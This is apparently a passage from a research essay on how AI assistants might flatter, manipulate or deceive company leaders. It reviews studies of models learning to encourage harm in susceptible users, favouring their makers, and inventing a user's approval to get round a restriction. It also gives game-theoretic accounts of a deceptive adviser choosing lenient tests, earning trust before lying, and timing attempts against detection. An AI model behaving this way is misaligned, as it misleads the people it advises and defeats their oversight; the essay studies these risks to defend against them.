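Overconfidence seems to explain only part of the link between flattery and strategic change. Overconfidence had a correlation of 0.24 with flattery and −0.26 with strategic change. If flattery affected strategy only by making leaders overconfident, the simple correlation between flattery and strategic change should be about 0.24 × −0.26, or −0.06. It was −0.29. Errors in measuring overconfidence and the stronger effect at struggling companies could each explain some of the gap. But flattery might also work in other ways, such as by persuading leaders that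 their colleagues support the strategy, or something else might cause both the flattery and the lack of change.

In a check especially relevant to AI, the researchers asked how often colleagues gave the chief executive bad news, for instance about the company's results, its competitors or how well the strategy was working. Flattered chief executives heard about as much bad news as the others but changed less.

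Conlon and Schwardmann found that a mildly sycophantic AI moved people away from their first leaning, probably by mentioning things they had overlooked. That finding may apply less well to chief executives defending their own strategy, who may hear the objections and explain them away by blaming the economy or the managers who carried out the plan. If flattery makes that easier, an assistant that praises a leader's judgement and then lists three faults in the plan may help less than expected.

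### What might protect leaders

Still, leaders probably have defences that most people lack. They are used to lobbyists, suppliers and ambitious subordinates trying to win them over. They can call on advisers who disagree with one another, and they usually know their own business far better than survey participants know public policy.

Experience with flatterers may be the weakest of these defences. Park and colleagues cite research showing that people readily recognise flattery aimed at others but are less suspicious of flattery aimed at themselves. People who are flattered search their memory for successes that support the compliment, and question it less if they have heard it before from other people. Skilled flatterers also disguise their praise, for example as a request for advice.

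Leaders seem to discount some sources. Positive press coverage was no longer clearly linked to sticking with a strategy once the researchers accounted for flattery by colleagues. They suggest that chief executives respect the opinions of other business leaders more than those of journalists. An executive's response to AI advice may therefore depend largely on whether they see the AI as a knowledgeable peer or as an outsider who has never run a company. The executives in the Nvidia experiment seem to have been impressed by ChatGPT's answers, which suggests they saw it as a peer.

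Knowledge of the field probably helps more against false claims than against praise. AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among better-informed listeners, and an executive who knows the sales figures can correct a wrong one. But no figure measures a chief executive's strategic judgement, because a company's results also depend on outside conditions such as a growing market or a recession. Park and colleagues argue that flattery is most influential when the other evidence is unclear or conflicting, as it is for many decisions that reach the top of a company.

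Rival advisers look like the best protection, provided they really disagree. Peers pulled the executives' Nvidia forecasts down, while ChatGPT pushed them up. In the survey, chief executives who sought advice from people who weren't their friends, or who had different backgrounds, were more likely to change strategy. This too is only a correlation, and open-minded leaders may both seek more advice and change course more readily. The critic who compared AI with biased technical advisers also relied on leaders hearing from more than one adviser.

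A formal board may not be enough to protect a chief executive against flattery, since the board's independence had no clear relation to how much flattery the executive received or how much the strategy changed. Westphal and Stern suggest this may be because deferential managers are more likely to become directors. They also describe earlier research in which directors who had limited a chief executive's control at one company were invited to fewer informal meetings and asked for advice less often by other directors. An executive whose human advisers have learned not to object may find even a fairly sycophantic AI refreshingly frank.

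Çelebi reports advice that executives should get a first assessment from AI and then have a team debate it. The Nvidia experiment did not test this combination, and the order could matter. If everyone has seen the AI's answer, or has consulted the same AI privately, the group will have fewer independent views to compare. Colleagues could write down their own judgements before consulting an AI or seeing its answer. The executive could also show them the whole conversation with the AI, including the compliments, since people are better at noticing flattery aimed at somebody else.

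## Whether models would aim influence at particular leaders

Training can teach a model to single out people who are easy to please, even if nobody intended it. That is very different from singling out a chief executive because of the decisions they can make. The persuasion experiments measured models' ability to persuade, and the flattery tests mostly measured a habit models show with nearly everyone. To steer leaders deliberately, a model would also have to be inclined to influence particular people without being instructed to.

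Suppose ten executives are about to vote on releasing a model, and each consults it. It gives nine of them balanced advice but tells the tenth, who has the casting vote, that release is clearly right. This could be an attempt to influence the vote, or the model could be agreeing with someone who already favoured release and is known to enjoy agreement. The company could find out by giving the casting vote to someone else. The model would be responding to power if the new holder got the one-sided advice, and to the tenth executive's tastes if that executive still got it.

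### How training on approval singles people out

A model can learn from people's ratings to respond to their tastes in this way, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used a small Llama model that had already been through safety training, and had other models play its users. In the most relevant test, the users told a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling, smoking or theft. Most users rated sensible advice highly, but a susceptible minority gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged the bad habit. The chatbot also saw a background note on each user, which hinted that the susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

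The training repeated four steps:

1. The chatbot replied to a batch of users. Its replies varied at random, so some were slightly more encouraging than others.
2. A model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up, and the bottom sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down.
4. They trained the chatbot to make replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely.

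Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while still giving the rest appropriate advice. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The chatbot called the plan "a clever one" and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

Some invented ratings show why training favours this selective behaviour.

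| Chatbot's behaviour | Rating from susceptible users | Rating from other users | Average if 2% are susceptible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 4 | 7 | 6.94 |
| Encourages everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 9 | 7 | 7.04 |

Encouraging only the susceptible users raises the chatbot's ratings slightly, whereas encouraging everyone would lower them sharply. The third step of the training could magnify this gain. Susceptible users are 2% of all users, but if they all gave top ratings, their conversations would make up about a third of those the researchers treated as successes.

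None of this requires the chatbot to have a plan. Each conversation in this test was a single exchange, rated immediately afterwards, so training never rewarded the chatbot for winning someone's trust to use later. It only had to learn which answers different people rate highly. Williams and colleagues also tried training on conversations of up to ten steps, but this was too unstable to make the model noticeably more harmful than training on one or two steps did. They expect longer-term manipulation to become more effective as training methods improve.

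The best evidence for something like a plan comes from the model's written reasoning. When the researchers had a trained model reason before it replied, its reasoning quite often showed a willingness to deceive susceptible users, nearly always on the grounds that it was for their own good. But the researchers warn that such reasoning may not reflect what produces the answer. It may have been a justification for behaviour that training had already rewarded.

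The chatbot could single out susceptible users without being told they were gullible. In a follow-up where half the users were susceptible, the notes didn't indicate which ones, but susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to encourage people who liked red, faster than it had learned when the notes hinted at gullibility. In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users.

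If a favourite colour can serve as a cue, a job title presumably can too. If senior people tended to reward agreement, a model trained on their ratings could learn to agree more with anyone whose calendar looked like an executive's. However, 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users in the spring of 2025 would have been about 10 million people, and the ratings of ten leaders would barely affect the training of such a product. A model is more likely to learn about a type of person, such as confident people who dislike contradiction, and then treat leaders of that type the same way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models already agree more readily with people who seem unwilling to hear disagreement. The risk would be greater if a company trained an internal model on the ratings of its own senior staff.

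A developer could easily miss selective behaviour. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. The public noticed the flattery in OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update within days, but might take much longer to notice a model that flattered only one user in fifty.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by having another model remove problematic conversations from the training data, which helped in some tests and backfired in others. For example, a chatbot that booked tickets had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. With the filter in place, it learned to talk users out of booking instead. An executive would probably notice a plain lie more easily than an adviser raising doubts about an inconvenient option.

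The researchers designed the susceptible users to reward harmful answers, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such ratings but not how often real people give them. The model was also small, although harmful behaviour emerged in larger models too when every user was susceptible.

### Models and the companies that made them

A model might also favour its own maker, whoever is asking. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of strongly positive and negative words and asked them to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each word. In their public chat interfaces, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude made the choice that favoured their own name between 87% and 98% of the time. A model with no preference would do so about half the time.

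GPT-4o's preference for GPT disappeared when the researchers used the interface for programmers, where the model wasn't told its name. When they told it that it was ChatGPT, it favoured GPT again, and when they told it that it was Gemini, it favoured Gemini.

The researchers then ran the same test with the names of AI companies and their chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In this table, 50% means no preference.

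| Model | Preference tested | Told its true identity (%) | Told it was the rival (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI over Google | 97.9 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI over Anthropic | 90.7 | 7.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google over OpenAI | 85.2 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google over Anthropic | 74.0 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4o | Altman over Pichai | 38.0 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o | Altman over Amodei | 80.2 | 66.5 |
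| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Pichai over Altman | 96.3 | 94.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Pichai over Amodei | 97.3 | 95.9 |

Giving the models a false identity reversed all four of their preferences between companies but none of their preferences between chief executives. It weakened their support for their own company's chief executive, significantly in three of the four comparisons. But GPT-4o favoured Pichai over Altman even when the researchers correctly told it that it was ChatGPT. Lehr and colleagues suggest that the models' existing associations with well-known people limited the effect of identity. On this evidence, models don't simply favour the head of the company that made them.

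Word associations may not affect advice, so the researchers also posed as people with decisions to make. Writing as an executive, they asked the models to assess a job candidate who had praised one AI model and dismissed another, or a security product built on one of those AI models. Writing as a hospital's representative, they asked how safe a medical chatbot was. In 20 of 24 tests, the models gave significantly higher ratings to the candidate or product that matched the identity the researchers had assigned to the model.

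The differences were often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, but some were larger. When researchers told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, it rated the medical chatbot 0.15 points safer if the chatbot ran on GPT rather than Gemini. When they told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, it rated the Gemini version 0.55 points safer. Telling models to be neutral made almost no difference.

The proposals were the same under either identity, so their merits can't explain why the ratings changed. This is good evidence that a model's advice can favour its own apparent interests without being told to. But the researchers did not compare executives with other users, so the results are not evidence that models target leaders. Still, they suggest that an executive who asks an assistant whether to replace it should also ask a rival's assistant. A useful next test would be to ask models whether a company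 should pause or shut down a model they believe to be themselves.

### Grok's praise of Elon Musk

In November 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began praising Musk absurdly in public posts. According to MobileSyrup (2025), Grok credited him with training in judo, karate, Brazilian jiu-jitsu and "no-rules street fighting". The Daily Beast describes a now-deleted post in which Grok said it would vaporise Slovakia to save Musk's brain.

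Musk wrote that Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial prompting", meaning that people had worded their questions to trick it. That may explain some of the posts, but The Daily Beast notes that many of the questions were open-ended. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* adds that the praise began around the time of an update to Grok a few days earlier, and that xAI did not explain why posts had disappeared. The timing makes the update a plausible cause but doesn't prove it was one.

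The episode is weak evidence about what Grok would tell Musk in private, because Grok was talking about Musk to other people. A chatbot that publicly calls Musk a genius might still give him a frank list of the faults in a product launch, and one that never praises its owner in public might agree with everything he proposes. Public praise is also much easier to catch. Strangers noticed Grok's posts and made fun of them, but few people would see bad advice in a private conversation.

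Researchers could test Grok's private advice by giving it the same flawed plan from two accounts, one that appeared to be Musk's and one that appeared to belong to another company's chief executive.

### How developers test for manipulation

Leading developers now test their models for manipulation, but much of this testing covers what a model can do when told to manipulate people. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* classes harmful manipulation as a form of misuse, alongside cyberattacks, and deals with misalignment separately. That classification fits a person using a chatbot to spread propaganda, but an AI that manipulated people for its own ends would belong in both categories.

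Google DeepMind has also measured how often a model manipulates people without instructions to do so. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, or read a set of cards with arguments for one side. The model always had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. The researchers told it to use manipulative tactics in some conversations and not to deceive anyone or invent information in others.

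In the conversations about policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers had asked for one, compared with 8.8% when they had not. The 8.8% figure is more useful here because the model chose those tactics itself, but it did not choose the goal or the person, so the experiment can't show whether it would try to influence anyone unprompted.

The extra manipulation did not make the model significantly more persuasive about policy. It influenced people more than the cards did, with or without instructions to manipulate. This fits the evidence from the persuasion experiments that AI changes minds mainly by supplying information. A developer who measured only how far people's opinions moved could therefore miss a change in the model's methods.

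Akbulut and colleagues counted eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, false urgency and speaking ill of others. Rushing's imaginary AI, which turned a politician against an adviser, would probably have used some of these. Flattery is not among the eight, so a model that won over an executive through praise alone would appear not to manipulate. The researchers also distinguish manipulation from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options. In simulated companies, models have pressured fictional executives when something threatened the models' goals, but this was coercion, not flattery.

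Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, sets two thresholds for harmful manipulation. To meet the higher one, a model must run a deceptive influence campaign with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing, much as Rushing's AI does.

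Anthropic's test, however, simulated a social media campaign rather than a relationship with one person. Over several simulated weeks, the model had to discourage people from voting or inflame divisions within a country, while the platforms banned some of its accounts. A version with reduced safety training scored medians of 29.5 and 28.5 on these tasks, near the maximum of 32. Anthropic says this is within the range for the higher threshold, but calls the result inconclusive. The targets were copies of Claude, so the test can't show whether a real person would come to trust the model. It is strong evidence that the model can organise a campaign, but very weak evidence about its influence on a chief executive. It also doesn't show whether the model would try this without being told to, because the researchers assigned the task.

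Anthropic's monitoring of how its own staff use the model provides better evidence about inclination, since the staff presumably include people who help decide what happens to the model. The monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. In fewer than 0.01% of the responses it covered, the model got round a restriction, sometimes by exaggerating what a user had authorised. In one case, the model needed a user's explicit approval to delete something and invented a quotation from the user. Anthropic believes the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursue a goal of its own. Even so, a model that invents a manager's approval could mislead everyone who acts on that approval.

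This monitoring is reassuring about obvious schemes, but it could easily miss a slight bias in advice. If an assistant mentioned six of the eight objections to a release, its answer would look good to a monitor. Someone would notice the bias only by comparing many conversations and finding that the same two objections were always missing.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the previous model in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. However, coding tasks offer few opportunities to flatter a leader. Astra also improved on a test of whether the model encourages users under 18 to rely on it emotionally. A similar test for executives could measure whether a model encourages them to rely on its judgement when they should ask a colleague.

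Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions to look for many kinds of misbehaviour, but accepts that some behaviours are too rare to measure well with any feasible number of sessions. A model that misled only ten people might never do so in a general test. But a developer knows who its own leaders are, so it could test directly whether the model's advice on a launch plan changes when the deciding vote moves from one leader to another.

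The model might recognise such a test and behave well for that reason. Anthropic said it withheld the full results of staged tests of blackmail and other extreme acts by Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). A request for comments on a launch plan looks much more like ordinary work, so it would probably be harder to recognise as a test.

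## What average effects imply about a small number of leaders

An average effect on thousands of people can't be used to calculate the chance that an AI will sway one particular executive on one decision. That chance depends on how close the executive already is to changing sides, and the outcome also depends heavily on how the organisation makes decisions. For illustration, suppose an AI has a 10% chance of misleading each of five leaders. It could win over a majority 10% of the time if they all rely on the same adviser and are misled together, but less than 1% of the time if each is misled independently.

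### From an average to one executive

Suppose five executives rate their support for releasing a model at 20, 35, 42, 60 and 75 out of 100, and each votes for release if their rating is above 50. Two would vote for it. An AI that raised every rating by 13 points, roughly the average effect in the experiments with debaters, would change only the vote of the executive at 42, but that would create a majority for release. If that executive had started at 30, the same 13 points would have changed no votes.

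Hackenburg and colleagues report that 48% of opponents switched sides after talking to AI. This could happen if every opponent had a 48% chance of switching, or if about half were sure to switch and the rest never would. In the second case, a particular executive's chance of switching would be close to either 0% or 100%, and we couldn't tell which from the average.

A real assistant may also never try to persuade anyone, so we estimate the risk to an executive by multiplying the chance that the AI gives bad advice by the chance that the executive accepts it. If an AI gives seriously bad advice on one major decision in 20, and the executive accepts such advice one time in 10, the AI misleads the executive on one major decision in 200. The next calculations assume the AI has already given bad advice.

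### One leader, a majority or all five

Suppose each of five leaders has a 10% chance of accepting a bad recommendation, and they judge it independently. The chance that all five reject it is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one accepts it is 41%.

A majority is much harder to win. The chance that three particular leaders accept and the other two reject is 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.081%. There are ten possible groups of three, so the chance that exactly three leaders accept is 0.81%. Adding the chances that four or five accept brings the total to 0.86%.

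If all five leaders rely completely on the same AI, they all accept the recommendation or all reject it. Each leader still has a 10% chance of accepting, but the chance that a majority accepts is now also 10%. The middle column of this table shows what happens if they follow the shared AI on half of such recommendations and judge independently on the rest.

| Who has to accept | Independent judgement (%) | Shared half the time (%) | Always shared (%) |
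|---|---|---|---|
| At least one leader | 41 | 25 | 10 |
| At least three | 0.9 | 5.4 | 10 |
| All five | 0.001 | 5.0 | 10 |

In every column, an average of 0.5 leaders accept each bad recommendation. A shared adviser makes it less likely that any leader is misled, but more likely that all of them are misled at once. Sharing an adviser is therefore safer for decisions that any one leader can take alone, and more dangerous for decisions that need a vote.

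Requiring more people to agree is a good safeguard only against an AI that pushes the organisation to act. If all five leaders must vote for a pause, an AI trying to prevent it has to sway only one of them. It has a 41% chance of doing so if each leader independently has a 10% chance of being swayed. An organisation worried about a misaligned AI might therefore want to require many votes to release a model and few to pause one.

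If two of the five already favour the bad option, the AI has to persuade only one of the other three, which gives it a 27% chance even if they judge independently. Majority voting protects a group only when its members usually resist. If each leader had a 60% chance of accepting, a majority would accept 68% of the time, so the group would do worse than one leader deciding alone.

### Repeated attempts

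An AI assistant that a leader uses every day has many chances to mislead them. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 2% chance that somebody detects it and stops the AI. If neither happens, the AI can try again. Each attempt is half as likely to succeed as to be detected, so an AI that keeps trying has about a one-in-three chance of succeeding before it is stopped.

The ratio between the chance of success and the chance of detection on each attempt determines the AI's final odds, and the number of attempts determines how close the AI gets to those odds. With ten attempts before a decision, the AI succeeds about 9% of the time, and with 100 attempts about 32%. If people dismiss half of the detected attempts as ordinary AI mistakes, the effective chance of detection falls to 1%, and the AI eventually succeeds half the time.

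These figures treat repeated attempts on the same leader as independent, which may be wrong. Leaving detection aside, if each attempt had a 1% chance of persuading any given leader, 100 attempts on each would persuade about 63% of them. But if 1% of leaders were always persuaded and the rest never were, 100 attempts on each would persuade only 1%. An experiment that made one attempt on each person would find an average of 1% in both cases.

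Sharing information about detected attempts can greatly reduce the risk. If ten companies use the same AI and don't share what they detect, the chance that it eventually misleads at least one of them is 98%. If a detection at any company stops the AI everywhere, the chance is again about one in three.

### An adviser that chooses the evidence

Detection is harder when the AI never says anything false. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how an adviser can sway a perfectly rational person by choosing what evidence to gather. In its example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict. Both initially put the chance of guilt at 30%, and the judge will convict if the evidence raises her estimate to at least 50%. The prosecutor must report the full results of the investigation but can decide what to investigate.

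The same numbers apply to an AI that wants a board to release new models. Suppose 30 of every 100 models are safe, and the board releases a model only if it thinks the model is at least as likely to be safe as unsafe. The board would release no models without a test, and the 30 safe ones with a perfect test.

The AI does best by choosing a test that passes all 30 safe models and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. A model that passes has exactly a 50% chance of being safe, so the board releases all 60 that pass. The board knows how lenient the test is and why the AI chose it, but releasing a model that passes is still just as good as rejecting it.

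The lenient test doesn't increase the number of correct decisions the board makes. Without the test, the board rejects all 100 models and is correct on 70 of them. With the test, it correctly releases 30 safe models and rejects 40 unsafe ones, which is also 70. Every model that fails the test is unsafe, but a model that passes is as likely to be unsafe as safe.

A stricter standard helps. If the board released a model only when it was at least 90% likely to be safe, the AI could get about 33 released, about three of them unsafe. Robertson extends the courtroom example to a judge who especially dislikes convicting innocent people. If a wrongful conviction hurts this judge twice as much as a correct verdict pleases them, they convict only when the chance of guilt is at least 75%, so the prosecutor can get convictions in at most 40% of cases.

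Robertson also shows that the prosecutor needs to know exactly how loss-averse the judge is. An AI that designs its test for a 50% standard will get nothing released if the board requires 51%. Tailoring added little to persuasion in most experiments, but knowing exactly how much evidence a board requires could be very valuable to an adviser that chooses the evidence. An assistant with access to the minutes of earlier meetings might be able to infer the board's standard.

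A second test may help less than expected. Suppose the board adds its own test, which catches half of the unsafe models that pass the first. If the AI doesn't expect this test, the board releases 45 models, of which 15 are unsafe. But if the AI knows about it in advance, it can loosen the first test to pass 60 of the 70 unsafe models. The board's test catches 30 of them, and the board again releases 60 models, half of them unsafe. The board would do better to have somebody else choose the first test.

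Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the adviser commits to a test before seeing the result, and that the listener knows how the test works. These assumptions are reasonable for a drug trial, whose design the company has to register in advance, but they poorly describe an executive's AI assistant, because the executive rarely knows which evidence the assistant did not look for. The model also assumes that both sides start with the same beliefs. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) drops that assumption.

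Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that 60% is the most any adviser could achieve in this example, whatever way it communicates. That limit applies only to a listener who reasons perfectly. A board that took every pass at face value would release all 100 models if the AI chose a test that every model passed. But real boards also hear from engineers, customers and regulators, and an AI may control little of that information.

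### An adviser that waits for the right moment

An adviser can also give honest advice to make a later lie more believable. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who is unsure of an adviser's motives. The adviser becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations then benefits from using that credibility to deceive the listener.

An AI that wants something its users don't want has the most reason to lie when the stakes are high. Suppose it would lose future influence worth 20 units to it if users caught it lying, and they catch half of its lies. A lie then loses it 10 units on average, so it would be honest about a budget worth 2 units to it and lie about a release worth 50. An executive who had checked a hundred of its budget recommendations and found them all sound would have learned little about whether to trust it on the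 release.

*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) gives an example in which a board can hire a trustee for up to five rounds. The trustee is worth 1 to the board in a round when they behave well and 0 when they behave badly, while a safe but mediocre candidate is always worth 0.5. The board believes there is a one-in-three chance that the trustee is reliable, so it wouldn't hire them if there were only one round.

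Over five rounds, the board does hire the trustee, because even an unreliable one has a reason to behave well:

1. In the first three rounds, both reliable and unreliable trustees behave well.
2. In the fourth, an unreliable trustee behaves badly half the time.
3. If the fourth round goes well, the board has an even chance of hiring the trustee again for the fifth, in which an unreliable trustee always behaves badly.

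After three perfect rounds, the board still thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the trustee is reliable, because an unreliable one would have behaved just as well. A good fourth round raises its estimate to one in two. The board does gain, since it gets at least three rounds of good work from someone it would otherwise have rejected. A misaligned AI that wanted to keep its influence might likewise give excellent advice for years.

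Suspicion can make honest advisers less useful too. In *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001), a decision-maker worries that an adviser may be biased towards one option. Recommending that option damages the adviser's reputation even if the advice is right. An honest adviser who wants people to keep listening may therefore recommend the opposite, and in extreme cases the advice conveys no information. An AI that had good reasons to favour a release might similarly advise delay to avoid looking self-interested.

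These models assume that the decision-maker learns the truth after each round, but an executive may wait years to learn whether a strategy was right, and may never learn what would have happened under the alternative. They also assume that the adviser stays the same. A company that replaces its AI every few months may trust the new one because of the old one's record. An AI also has less reputation to protect when its replacement is expected soon, much like the trustee in the last round.

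It is also unclear whether language models plan like these advisers. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) put a model in a similar position. The model earned a fee for every task a user gave it, even if it failed, and the user saw the outcome only afterwards. The researchers told the model its true chance of success, but it still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail.

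The researchers calculate that with such reports, users would lose 68% of what they could gain from delegating. Most of that loss would remain even if users understood the AI's incentives, because the reports no longer contain the information users need. Assuming the AI is honest doesn't help either, since a failure would then look like bad luck to users and the AI could bluff without harming its reputation.

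The model sometimes bluffed less than the theory predicted, apparently because it underestimated both how likely the user was to give it the task and how secure its reputation was. The experiment shows that a model can misrepresent its knowledge when it has an incentive to, but the researchers supplied that incentive, so the result doesn't show that an executive's assistant would do the same.

A leader could threaten never to trust an AI again after it lies, but might find the threat hard to carry out. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies a listener with only one expert. After a lie, both may do better if the listener starts listening again, so the expert has less to fear from lying. The paper proves that the listener then always does worse than with the best result firm threats could achieve. A company with a second AI ready to take over could make a more believable threat than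 one that could not work without the first.

A shared record could also discourage lies. Best and Quigley (2017) model an adviser who deals with a series of listeners, each of whom can see the earlier advice and imperfect evidence about whether it was right. A lie to one listener can therefore reduce the adviser's influence over all the later ones. If executives kept a common log of an AI's advice and how it turned out, a lie to one executive could make the others more careful.

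Starting an AI on small decisions and moving gradually to larger ones seems prudent. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, find that stakes should grow this way when there may be a large conflict of interest, although in their model the listener may be biased, not the adviser. But the largest decisions then come last, when a deceptive AI has the least future influence over an executive to lose. Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, suggests that leaders may also be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes get large.

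### What matters about an organisation

The most useful facts about an organisation are how many people must agree, how independent their advice is, whether anyone can check that advice and how often they consult the AI. The table below shows how the first two work together for five leaders who each have a 10% chance of accepting a bad recommendation, except in the second row.

| Arrangement | Votes needed | Chance of approval (%) |
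|---|---|---|
| All five share one AI | 3 | 10 |
| All five share one AI but are half as likely to accept | 3 | 5 |
| Three share an AI, two judge independently | 3 | 10 |
| Three share an AI, two judge independently | 4 | 1.9 |
| Two share an AI, three judge independently | 3 | 2.8 |
| All five judge independently | 3 | 0.9 |

Training that made all five leaders half as easy to mislead would help less than giving three of them independent advice. Giving only two of them independent advice would not help, because the other three would still form a majority. The organisation would then have to find a third independent adviser or require four votes instead of three.

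Real independence is hard to arrange because leaders influence one another, and several of their sources may trace back to one AI, as in Rushing's story about the politician. Even separate conversations aren't necessarily independent, since the executives who consulted ChatGPT privately still raised their Nvidia forecasts on average.

The value of a second model's opinion depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a leader who relies on one model has a 10% chance of being misled, and then starts following its recommendations only if a second model supports them. If the second model supports 10% of the first one's bad recommendations, the chance falls to 1%. If it supports 60% of them, perhaps because both models read the same misleading report, the chance falls only to 6%. Leaders also need to decide in advance what to do when the models disagree. Rushing thinks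 a procedure for settling such disagreements could still produce useful answers.

Checking a few claims at random is unlikely to catch a single lie. If an AI made 37 claims in a conversation, as in the experiments with debaters, and one were false, checking five at random would catch it only 14% of the time. But if the AI told one lie in every conversation, five claims were checked each time, and each lie had a 1% chance of success, the AI would succeed before anyone caught it only about one time in 15. Checking the claims the decision depends on should work better.

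Too much suspicion is also harmful. An executive who rejected every recommendation would never fall for a bad one, but would get no benefit from the AI. *Verification Required* (2026) describes tests in which AI systems can use tools to check a sender's claims. The tests measure the systems' scepticism, their "paranoia" (suspicion of true claims), and how efficiently they check. Fact-checking would not catch an AI that chose a lenient test and reported the result accurately. Someone would have to ask which other tests it could have chosen.

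Frequent contact gives an AI more chances to mislead a leader and may also stop its influence from fading. Suppose a conversation moves an executive by 10 points and 40% of the effect remains a month later, which is close to what *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found. If each monthly conversation adds 10 points to what remains, the effect rises from 10 to 14, then to 15.6, and levels off at about 16.7. If each conversation only restores the original effect, it never exceeds 10.

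Daily contact makes the difference much larger. An effect that fades by 3% a day has about 40% left after a month. If each day's conversation adds one point, the total eventually approaches 33 points, but if each conversation only restores the first day's effect, the total stays at one point. It is still unclear which is closer to the truth.

The effect also probably fades more slowly over time. If it kept fading by 3% a day, no more than about 1% would remain after five months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% of AI's effect remained after five to ten months. Part of the effect may therefore last.

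A waiting period before a major decision would reduce the AI's influence only if the executive stopped discussing the decision with the AI. After a month's break, a 10-point effect might fall to four points, but it might not fall at all if the executive kept discussing the release with the AI every day.
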